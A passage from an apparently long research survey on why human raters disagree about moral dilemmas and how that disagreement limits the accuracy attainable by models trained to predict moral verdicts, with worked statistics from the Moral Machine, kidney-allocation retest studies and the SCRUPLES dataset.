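- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some territories with French ties.

The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. The preference for people crossing legally was about equally strong in all three clusters. Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give answers closer to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49.

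Countries differ mostly in how much weight people give a factor, and much less often in its direction. A country with a low rescaled score for age has a weaker preference for the young than average, not a preference for the old. In the researchers' plot of 87 countries, the age effects are roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which means visitors spared the young in about 70% to 80% of decisions. Visitors in nearly all countries also preferred to spare women, though by varying amounts.

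Countries that share the same preferences can still reach opposite verdicts when two factors conflict, if they weight those factors differently. For example, two countries might both prefer to spare the young and people who cross legally. If a child crosses on red and an old man crosses on green, a majority in one country may spare the child while a majority in the other spares the man. A judge trained on one country's answers could then be wrong about the majority verdict in the other.

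The results for the smallest countries are also imprecise. A country with 101 respondents who each completed one session would supply about 200 decisions on age, giving a margin of error of about ±0.12. That is more than half the width of the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so small countries could easily be misplaced.

### Disagreement between individuals

The researchers also compared groups of people, using the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey about themselves. Age, sex, income, education, politics and religion all had small effects, and none of them reversed a preference. For instance, male respondents favoured women over men, though less strongly than female respondents did. Awad and colleagues conclude that this individual variation is not essential information for policymakers.

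That conclusion fits differences between demographic groups, but it does not imply that individuals agree. If men and women both spare the young about three times in four, sex explains almost none of the disagreement over age, but people of the same sex still disagree with each other. At a rate of 74.5%, two random visitors facing the same age dilemma would give the same answer about 62% of the time. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since some age dilemmas must be more lopsided than others.

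The published effects also don't show whether people disagree with each other or whether each person's own answers vary. The AMCE would be 0.49 if 74.5% of people always spared the young and everyone else always spared the old, but also if every person spared the young about three times in four. Response stability, the rate at which a person repeats their own most common answer to the same item, would be perfect in the first case and could be much lower in the second. The Moral Machine could not measure it because the site draws from about 26 million possible dilemmas, so visitors almost never see the same one twice.

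The public Moral Machine data include individual decisions. Visitors made roughly six million decisions on only about 8,300 distinct age dilemmas, an average of more than 700 per dilemma, so anyone could work out how visitors split on many identical items. This would not work for the dilemmas about the number of lives, where a similar number of decisions is spread over some 21 million versions. Researchers have since used the data to fit neural networks and build voting systems, and both uses depend on individual choices as well as averages.

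### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The website also had a section where every visitor judged the same three older dilemmas. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 per country. In all three dilemmas, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one.

| Dilemma | How the one person dies | Average approval of the sacrifice | Pairwise agreement at that rate |
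|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The man diverts the boxcar to a side track, where it hits the person | 81% | 0.69 |
| Loop | The side track leads back to the five, and the person's body stops the boxcar | 72% | 0.60 |
| Footbridge | The man pushes a large person off a bridge to slow the boxcar | 51% | 0.50 |

The order of approval was the same in every country, highest for Switch and lowest for Footbridge. Earlier studies had found a similar but less certain pattern. Many Labs 2, a 19-country project, found significantly more approval for Switch than for Loop in 11 countries, while two of its smallest samples showed slightly more approval for Loop. The larger dataset is good evidence that people nearly everywhere respond to the same features, such as whether the death is a means or a side effect.

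The judgment that pushing someone is worse than flipping a switch is probably the most universal result in the field, but people who share it are still deeply divided about what to do. Footbridge is about as hard as a case can be, yet two raters who disagree about it might readily agree on that ranking. A judge could learn the ranking from any of the 42 countries. The majority verdict on Footbridge is much less likely to hold from one country to another, because approval varied considerably between countries and a small shift is enough to reverse the majority.

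A different sample could also have changed the majority verdict on Footbridge. Of the roughly 20,000 people who completed a survey, 75% were men and 75% were under 32. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that approval of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge has risen over the decades, to about 45% to 60% among people born after 1990, so an older sample might well have rejected pushing the man.

They also warn against treating two countries as representatives of East and West. Americans are among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person, while people in China and Japan are among the least willing in Asia, so comparing only those countries exaggerates the gap. Approval of the sacrifice was higher where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 depending on the dilemma. This may be because people tend to distrust those who endorse such sacrifices,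 and losing trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. The social pressure may change what people believe or only what they are willing to say, and a rater's label would be the same in either case.

### Within regions and between them

If most disagreement lay between cultures, a developer could solve much of the problem by collecting separate labels for each region. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) provides a test of this idea, although it studies offensive language rather than moral dilemmas. Its 4,309 participants, from 21 countries grouped into eight regions, rated English social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive to extremely offensive. At least three people in every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

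Chance-corrected agreement among raters ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and everyone else. North Americans agreed with one another slightly more than with outsiders (0.14 against 0.11), while raters in the region that includes China agreed equally with both groups. Region clearly mattered, but accounting for it would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

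The scores are low partly because half the comments came from a pool selected to be divisive. When people were grouped by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, a group that placed little value on purity reached an internal agreement of 0.18, higher than any region. Other groups agreed no more than the regions did, and one scored only 0.07.

Davani and colleagues also list comments on which regional majorities differed. For example, most raters in North America and Latin America found a remark about transgender students offensive, while most in Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa did not. With as few as three raters per region, some of these differences could be due to chance. All the raters also had to read English well, so they may resemble one another more than the wider populations of their regions do.

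Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe also said more often that they did not understand a comment, about 6% of the time compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. North Americans may have been more willing to admit confusion, since they are unlikely to have found English comments harder to read. If so, the ratings from other regions include more guesses.

### When raters can refuse to choose

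The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore whether someone is a man or a woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people appear to prefer unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half had to choose between two groups, and the rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

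Among people who had to choose, 87.7% said the car should save women over men. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. The majority label therefore changed from "save women" to "treat equally", and pairwise agreement rose from 0.78 to at least 0.96. The forced choice hid the preference that nearly all of them shared and made people look more divided than they were about the policy they wanted.

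About 80% chose to treat people equally regardless of age. The main exception was the number of lives, where equal treatment was not the most common answer. In a further study by Bigman and Gray, nearly 90% of people preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are in danger, over one that also considers age, sex and status.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. The first two options used the word "kill" for sacrificing one group to save the other, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have been worded as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering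 personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and a small majority now wanted the car to favour people who crossed the road legally over those who crossed illegally. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex rather than favour women.

The reply also points out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in their choices. As a rough check, if 80% of visitors had ignored age and the other 20% had always spared the young, the AMCE would have been 0.20, far below 0.49. So either the Moral Machine's visitors cared more about age than Bigman and Gray's respondents, or many people who endorse equal treatment as a policy still save the child when they have to pick someone. A person can consistently do both, because the policy question is about a rule for all cars and the dilemma is about a choice in one crash.

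In Awad and colleagues' study, 585,531 visitors used sliders after finishing the dilemmas to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common position for women versus men, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course. It was also the most common for social status, even though visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas. On the sliders, they still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally.

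The slider answers largely support Bigman and Gray on sex, fitness and status, but not on age. However, the sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may have no single, settled preference for either method to uncover. If so, the majority label for age depends partly on how the researcher asks the question, and recruiting more raters from more countries would not change that.

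## Where the disagreement comes from

Raters can split 60 to 40 on a moral question for very different reasons. When the question is whether the teacher should report a friend who bullies students, some raters may click without reading. Some may picture worse bullying than others do, or doubt that the school would act on a report. On a seven-point scale, two people with the same opinion may choose 5 and 7. A few raters would answer differently if asked again next week. Others have settled but conflicting views about loyalty and duty.

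All of these make one rater's answer harder to predict, but they matter differently for the other two targets. Rewriting a vague scenario could change the majority's verdict, but probably wouldn't if that verdict is based on settled values. If the question has a correct answer, a verdict based on a factual mistake deserves less weight, but it is much harder to dismiss one based on unusual values.

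Treating every disagreement as an error can also lead to the wrong remedy, because penalizing raters doesn't fix a vague question. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on labelling teams. It separates raters' errors from disagreement caused by vague instructions, items that contain too little information, and answers that depend on personal values. It cites a study in which managers responded to low agreement by rejecting many raters' work and refusing to pay them.

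| Source of disagreement | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | Repeat easy items, on which attentive raters rarely change their answer |
| Missing detail | Give half the raters a version that supplies the detail, and see whether they agree more |
| Factual beliefs | Ask raters what they believe, or stipulate the fact, then compare verdicts |
| Use of the scale | Ask raters to rank acts instead of scoring them |
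| Wavering | Put the same item to the same rater on several occasions |
| Settled values | Rule out the other sources, then check whether a rater's verdicts on new items follow the same priorities |

### Missing details, factual beliefs and scales

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why raters disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. One common cause was a request with more than one valid reading, where each answer addressed a different reading. Moral scenarios can also be read in more than one way. Putting parsley on a roommate's eggs is harmless unless the roommate is allergic to it, and if a one-line description doesn't mention allergies, raters can make different assumptions.

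Raters of Shafiei and colleagues' everyday dilemmas agreed barely more once they had read what the consequences were, so different guesses about consequences explain little of their disagreement. Other details might have mattered more. Raters may also disbelieve a scenario's stated facts. For example, someone who reads that a heavy drinker will gain 20 years of life from a transplant may still assume that he will ruin the new organ.

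The response scale can also cause disagreement. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. They largely agreed about how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic. A companion article, *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade), reports that people agreed when they used a scale from 0 to 6. Dollars have no upper limit, so people who were equally outraged still had to decide how much money their outrage was worth.

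Two raters can rank acts identically without giving any act the same score, even on a short scale. One might score three acts 2, 3 and 4 while the other scores them 5, 6 and 7. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, a paper on first impressions, describes a way to measure such differences by dividing the variation in ratings into parts due to the face, the rater, and the combination of the two. For moral ratings, the rater's part would capture a tendency to give harsher scores throughout, which may reflect stricter moral views as well as different use of the scale. The combined part would capture a rater's particular objections to particular acts. It would also include any inconsistency in a rater's own scores, unless raters scored the same acts more than once.

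### Asking the same rater again

Someone who chooses the same option eight times out of ten when an item is repeated has a response stability of 80%. Few researchers measure this kind of consistency. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported whether raters agreed with themselves over time. When they raised the idea of checking one's own earlier work, one interviewee replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

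*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* correlated raters' scores for unfamiliar faces with their own later scores and with other people's. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 with their own scores and 0.79 with others', so people shared nearly all of the stable part of their judgments. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so personal standards could account for much more of the stable part.

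Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether people give the same answers when they judge the same moral dilemmas twice. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six situations in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", and answered again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The average correlation between the two rounds was 0.66. Between rounds, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. The share that crossed the midpoint ranged from 8% on the most stable dilemma to 20% on the least stable.

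Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so many of these changes were larger than a shift from 3 to 5. Of the participants, 54% crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, so a few erratic people did not cause most of the crossings. These figures already exclude everyone who failed an attention check.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated their questions many more times in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 52 people provided usable data from up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. Stability was 99% or higher on the three pairs where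 nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% on the three controversial ones.

A stability of 86% implies more wavering than 14% of ratings crossing the midpoint. If everyone has stability *s*, two answers from the same person differ with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is 24% when *s* is 86%. For two answers to differ only 14% of the time, *s* would have to be about 92%.

The easy pairs provide a check on carelessness. Half of a rater's random clicks will land on their usual choice, so a stability of 99% on these pairs allows for random clicking about 2% of the time, which would lower stability on the hard pairs by only about one percentage point. Participants also took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, the opposite of what haste would produce. This applies only to people who passed the attention checks, and an unscreened crowd could be much more careless.

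*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They wavered most on pairs that were close calls by their own standards. Boerstler and colleagues had found the same, but they estimated each person's standards partly from the repeated answers, so the wavering itself could have made a pair look close. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the standards from the other pairs.

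Raters' inconsistency isn't limited to moral questions. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Raters may not be aware that they waver. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judging how one sentence relates to another could select several labels if they were unsure, but 83% of their responses had only one. The researchers infer that most of the variation is between individuals. That may be right, but a person who gives one clear answer today can still give a different one next week.

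### One pair of kidney patients

We can use one of the controversial pairs to separate disagreement between raters from raters changing their own answers. Patient A is underweight, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and could work 20 hours a week afterward. Patient B is obese, has no dependents and has waited three years, but would gain 20 years and could work 40 hours a week. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time, with an average stability of 86.4%.

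Suppose two raters both lean towards A and each gives their usual answer 86% of the time. They agree when both give that answer or both depart from it, which happens with probability 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76. Two random raters agree on this pair with probability only 0.53² + 0.47² = 0.50, so wavering alone does not explain the split. If everyone had leaned towards the same patient with this stability, that patient would have received about 86% of the choices. The actual split of 53% to 47% fits a population in which about 54% lean towards A and 46% towards B.

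Some raters also answered much more consistently than others. Fifteen participants always chose the same patient, while eight chose their usual patient less than 70% of the time. Allowing for these differences in consistency, two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for two answers from different people. By this measure, raters' own inconsistency accounts for roughly two fifths of the disagreement on this pair, and differences between raters account for the rest.

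These calculations assume that raters answer independently of one another and of their own earlier answers. The second assumption is weaker. Someone who chose A on a whim on the first day, then recognised the pair and repeated that answer, would look like a person with a settled view. The shuffling and the dozens of other pairs make this less likely, but participants could see the pair up to 20 times.

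Stability estimates are also biased upwards when there are few repetitions, because a rater's most frequent answer is treated as their usual one even if it was most frequent by chance. Someone who answers by flipping a coin has a true stability of 50%. If they are asked twice, their answers will agree half the time, for a score of 100%, and differ half the time, for a score of 50%, so their average score is 75%. The average falls to about 66% with six repetitions, 62% with ten and 59% with 20. Most participants in the kidney study saw the pair between ten and 20 times, so coin-flippers would have scored around 60%, far below the observed 86%. The bias is tiny for people whose true stability is 80% or more.

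This is evidence against treating moral hard cases as coin flips, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's model does. Raters' wavering also makes a population look more evenly divided than it is. In the hypothetical survey of 100 dilemmas, a 60 to 40 split among raters with 86% stability would mean about 64% lean towards the majority's verdict.

Boerstler and colleagues made a broader comparison by training a small statistical model on each person's answers from each session. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 80% of possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. But this gap probably understates how much people differ from one another, because each session's model learned from at most 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned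 from all their sessions. Even an artificial rater that followed fixed rules perfectly produced session models that agreed only 89% of the time.

### Reasoned and arbitrary changes

If a rater thinks about the bullying teacher for a week and notices something she had missed, her second answer is better evidence of the correct verdict than her first. If she is only wavering, neither answer is better evidence than the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. So if the question has a single correct answer, a rater who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time must be wrong at least 14% of the time.

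The researchers looked for signs of reasoning by inviting participants back for a third round, and received 241 usable responses. People who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again on the same dilemma, which put them back on their original side. Measures of open-mindedness and reflectiveness poorly predicted who would change. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. People are not very good at reporting why they changed their minds, but together these results suggest that most of the changes were arbitrary.

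Keswani and colleagues found more mixed results. They split participants at the median on two measures: how stable their answers were, and how stable the models fitted to each session were. Participants with stable answers relied on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired and taking shortcuts, and their choices fit both explanations. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave each characteristic.

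For that last group, a model trained on one session generally made more errors the further ahead it predicted. If these people had been wavering around fixed priorities, the model should have made similar numbers of errors on every later session. So some of their priorities seem to have drifted, although drift over two weeks could be arbitrary.

Some ratings may not express a moral view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 inconsistencies, chosen because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as cases where the rater probably had no real preference. Because only large inconsistencies were chosen, these figures do not show how common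 such ratings are overall. Inconsistencies on questions about values mostly looked like people weighing real considerations differently each time.

The wording of a request may also affect how people rate it. One test of this used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, one person's scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so some of these gaps may come from ordinary inconsistency rather than the wording.

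In the same data, less consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings tend to be more permissive. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, discarding inconsistent raters may remove a point of view as well as noise.

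Philosophers have debated how much irrelevant circumstances affect people's intuitions, and Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* that the effect is smaller than he once believed. Earlier experiments suggested that washing one's hands or drinking something disgusting could change moral judgments, but later attempts to repeat these results failed. Experiments that change the scenario itself have replicated much better. Surroundings such as a smelly room are therefore unlikely to explain why moral judgments waver. Still, professional philosophers seem to be susceptible to some of the same irrelevant influences as ordinary people.

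Knobe's evidence concerns group averages, so it is compatible with the retest studies. If equal numbers of people cross the midpoint in each direction, the group's answer stays the same even if many of its members change theirs. He also suggests that most people consistently feel some pull towards both sides. A person who feels both pulls could easily answer differently from one week to the next.

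### What stays constant between raters

Repeating a question shows how much raters waver, but stable disagreement can also come from how they interpret the question, not only from their values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answer every time while judging different things. The same could happen in a moral survey if some people take "wrong" to mean that the law should forbid an act and others take it to mean that they would feel guilty about doing it. Researchers can detect this by asking raters to explain their answers, or by looking for items that two groups answer differently even though their members answer similar items alike.

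Comparing a rater's answers across related items gives better evidence of settled principles. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* reports an experiment in which people judged six versions of one case that differed only in a single number. Of the participants, 55% judged the action acceptable in every version and 18% in none. The other 27% changed their verdict, mostly at the number where the action would cause harm if everyone who wanted to do it did.

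The participants appear to have been following different moral rules, since random answers would not produce this pattern. If each answer had, say, a 70% chance of being "acceptable", only about 12% of people would accept all six versions and fewer than one in a thousand would reject all six. However, some participants may have noticed that the versions were similar and tried to be consistent.

The kidney data contain similar personal patterns. Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices better than a language model trained on everyone's answers. The models also differed in design, which may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that people apply their own priorities consistently across pairs of patients. Those priorities could still rest on factual beliefs. A rater who consistently passes over obese patients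 may think they deserve a kidney less, or that the operation is more likely to fail. To find out which, a researcher could tell raters that weight doesn't affect the outcome and see whether they still take it into account.

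## How a limit on accuracy is calculated from disagreement

When raters split 60 to 40 on a question, a judge predicting a randomly chosen rater's verdict can be right at most 60% of the time, by always giving the majority's verdict. If a share p of raters says yes and the judge says yes with probability q, the two match with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). When p is above one half, this probability increases with q, so the judge does best by always saying yes.

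The prediction ceiling is therefore the average share of raters on the majority's side. In the hypothetical survey of 100 dilemmas, it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81. Even the best possible judge will get the other 19% of predictions wrong.

This ceiling applies to a judge that knows the question but not the rater. For the pair of kidney patients that split participants 53 to 47, the ceiling is 53%. A judge that also knew each participant's usual answer could have been right about 86% of the time, the participants' average response stability.

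### Why agreement between raters is not the ceiling

A model can score higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other, though researchers often treat that rate as the upper limit. In the survey, pairwise agreement was 0.751, and a judge that always named the majority verdict would score six percentage points higher.

The two figures differ because a second rater may hold the minority view, which is a poor predictor of another rater's verdict. On a question that splits raters 60 to 40, two random raters agree 52% of the time, while the judge agrees with a random rater 60% of the time.

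If raters answer yes-or-no questions independently and their pairwise agreement is P, the ceiling on accuracy is between P and (1 + √(2P − 1))/2.

To prove the lower limit, suppose a share m of raters takes the majority's side on some question, so that m is between 0.5 and 1. Pairwise agreement on the question is m² + (1 − m)². Subtracting this from m gives

m − m² − (1 − m)² = (1 − m)(2m − 1)

Neither factor on the right can be negative, so the majority share is at least as large as the agreement. This holds for every question, so it also holds for the averages.

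The upper limit follows from the majority's lead on each question, d = 2m − 1, which is 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.2 on the hard ones. The majority share on a question is (1 + d)/2 and the agreement is (1 + d²)/2, so the average of d² over all questions is 2P − 1. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average lead is at most √(2P − 1) and the average majority share is at most (1 + √(2P − 1))/2.

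For the survey, the ceiling lies between 0.751 and 0.854. It would be at the lower limit if about half the questions were unanimous and the rest split evenly, and at the upper limit if every question split about 85 to 15. The ceiling depends only on how raters split, whatever their reasons. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's coin-flip model, in which raters all agree on easy items and answer hard ones at random, describes the first case when the answers are balanced. The ceiling would then equal the agreement rate.

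The limits are furthest apart when P is 0.625, where the ceiling is between 0.625 and 0.75. Using agreement as the ceiling on yes-or-no questions therefore understates it by at most 12.5 percentage points. For example, pairs of raters chose the same action on an average of 66% of Shafiei and colleagues' everyday dilemmas, so the best possible judge would correctly predict a rater from the same population between 66% and 78% of the time. On the question of who would benefit, the range is 96% to 98%.

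With more than two possible answers, agreement is still a lower limit on the ceiling, but the upper limit becomes √P.

### A simulated model that beats the agreement rate

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the mistaken claim in widely cited papers, university lectures and slides by textbook authors. An earlier review had listed 20 systems that exceeded the agreement rate between annotators. The mistake can waste effort. One group collected a new dataset of word similarities partly because models had reached the agreement rate on older datasets, and the group thought those datasets could no longer measure improvement.

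Richie and colleagues simulated two raters who answered yes or no to items that differed in a single number, x. Each rater said yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so their answers were nearly random when x was close to zero and more predictable as x moved away from zero. Both raters labelled 100 test items, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to the training labels and repeated the simulation 100 times.

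The model agreed with the raters at a kappa of 0.35, while the raters agreed with each other at only 0.16. The rule that generated the answers is known, and it implies that two raters agree on about 59% of items and that the prediction ceiling is about 67.5%. That ceiling corresponds to a kappa of 0.35, so the model had reached it.

A second experiment tested when this advantage disappears. The researchers varied how consistent the raters were, how far apart their thresholds for saying yes were, and whether they also responded to a second number that the model was not given. In some versions, the model answered with some randomness instead of always giving the more likely answer. The model beat the raters' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations.

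All eight failures involved the hidden number. In seven of them, the model's answers were also partly random. In the eighth, the model always gave the likelier answer, but the hidden number mattered a good deal and the raters were very consistent and had identical thresholds, so their agreement came partly from information the model lacked. The same could happen with moral verdicts if, for example, all the raters recognise a remark as an insult but the model fails to detect it.

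Systematic differences between raters made it easier for the model to agree with each rater more than the raters agreed with each other, because it learned a compromise between them. A moral judge trained on ratings from two opposed groups could do the same, and its higher agreement score would not mean that it understood the dilemmas better than either group.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

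The survey's splits are assumed to be known, but a real dataset usually has only a few votes per item, and small groups look more united than the population they come from. When three people answer a question that splits the population 60 to 40, the larger side gets either two thirds of the votes or all of them, averaging 76%. A researcher who treated the observed majority shares as the population's would estimate the survey's ceiling at about 0.88 with three raters per question, or 0.85 with five, instead of 0.81.

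Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, since any two different raters are a fair sample of the pairs in the population. With enough questions, two raters per question are sufficient to recover the limits of 0.751 and 0.854.

To get a single figure instead of a range, Lourie and colleagues developed an estimator called BEST for SCRUPLES, their dataset of Reddit stories and paired actions. It estimates the score of an oracle that knows every item's label distribution but not how any particular rater voted:

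1. Count the votes for each answer on each item.
2. Treat the votes on an item as independent draws from that item's true label distribution. The counts then follow what statisticians call a multinomial distribution.
3. Assume that the label distributions themselves follow a Dirichlet distribution, which has one adjustable positive number for each possible answer. Small numbers describe a dataset of nearly unanimous items, and large equal numbers describe one where most items are evenly split. Choose the numbers that make the observed votes most probable.
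4. For each item, add its vote counts to these numbers. The result is a new Dirichlet distribution, which shows how plausible each possible split is for that item.
5. Draw a plausible split for every item, let the oracle predict from those splits, and score its predictions against the recorded votes. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

The fourth step corrects for small groups. If the fitted numbers are 1 and 1 and all three raters say yes, adding their votes gives 4 and 1, an average split of 80 to 20. A unanimous vote of three is then evidence that opinion is lopsided, but not proof that everybody agrees.

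Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets where they knew the oracle's real score. The estimated accuracy was off by 0.1% when the simulation resembled their Reddit stories. It was off by 1.1% when each item had only three votes, and also when the label distributions came from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one.

These tests kept the assumption that raters vote independently. This is doubtful on Reddit, where users can read other people's verdicts before giving their own, although the comments appear below the reply form. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from the same forum. After giving a verdict, some participants saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them. They then switched sides or became less confident in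 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group that was not shown this. They did so more often when more users disagreed.

If some Reddit users move towards the majority after reading the comments, the recorded splits are more lopsided than private verdicts would be, and the estimated ceiling is too high for predicting the verdict of someone who hasn't read them. The experimental result may not apply to Reddit, because seeing a percentage is different from reading a page of comments, and a drop in confidence doesn't necessarily change a vote.

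The method also assumes that the number of votes an item receives is unrelated to its verdicts. Stories that provoke an argument might attract more comments, which would violate this assumption too.

### People, models and the oracle on SCRUPLES

Lourie and colleagues report their results as macro F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often a predictor is right when it gives that answer with the share of items with that label that it correctly identifies. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare answer such as "nobody was wrong" counts as much as a common one.

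| Test set | Best model in 2020 | People | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories, five possible answers | 0.305 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Pairs of actions, two possible answers | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

People score below the oracle, and agreement is below the ceiling, because each person gives their own verdict instead of trying to name the most popular one. The gap between the human score and the oracle is much larger for the stories than for the pairs. A model that scored higher than people on the stories could still be far below the oracle, so the human score is a poor target.

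These scores compare predictions with the recorded majority label, so the target is the outcome of a small vote rather than one person's verdict, and that outcome can differ from the population's majority view. If five raters answered each question in the survey, the minority view would win the vote on about 32% of hard questions, and a judge that knew the population's majority on every question would match only 87% of the recorded labels. BEST is also not a strict maximum for F1, because the oracle names the most likely answer, which the researchers acknowledge isn't the optimal strategy for every metric.

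The 2020 models were early language models fine-tuned on the data. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on SCRUPLES stories without fine-tuning them. Given only the instructions, the models matched 35% to 55% of the labels. The best result, 65.6%, came from Claude Sonnet 4 when its prompt included five worked examples with brief reasoning. The best result on ETHICS was 96%, but its builders removed disputed items, and its items are also shorter and have only two possible answers.

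It's hard to say how close Claude's 65.6% is to the limit, because it is an accuracy figure and the oracle's 0.707 is a macro F1. In the original test set, a baseline that always blamed the other person, whatever the story, had a macro F1 of 0.161, which implies that about 67% of the stories carry that label. If Thomas and colleagues used a similar mix, this baseline would have matched slightly more labels than Claude did. Claude was much better at finding the rarer answers, though. Its F1, weighted by how common each answer is, was 0.68, against about 0.54 for the baseline. Newer models may do better on both measures.

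Some errors of recent models clearly don't come from disagreement among raters. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used 11,270 posts from the forum, all with at least 70% of users agreeing about whether the poster was at fault. Average agreement with the majority was roughly 84% to 89%, so the prediction ceiling should be about that high. The researchers rewrote each post with the genders changed and gave the versions to GPT-5 mini and three open models.

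Changing one person's gender changed the verdict in 5% to 19% of comparisons, depending on the model. If most readers would have given both versions the same verdict, the model was wrong about one version in each changed pair, which alone gives an error rate of about 3% to 10%. Some of these changes reflect the models' inconsistency, since they sometimes gave different verdicts on an identical post. Sharma and colleagues also found that the models cleared the poster in about 75% to 96% of cases.

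A better estimate of the ceiling for Reddit verdicts should be possible with the dataset described in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which contains 22,451 dilemmas from the forum and every individual judgment of them. The paper scores each dilemma's consensus from 0.5 to 1.0. For a yes-or-no verdict, this score is the observed majority share. Averaging the scores would give a first estimate of the ceiling, though the scores for dilemmas with few comments would be somewhat too high.

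### How much the estimate can move

The choice of estimator can determine whether a model appears to have reached its limit. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows this for emotions rather than moral verdicts, using online comments with an average of 3.4 raters each. The best available classifiers were wrong on these comments about 38% to 39% of the time when choosing among seven emotion categories.

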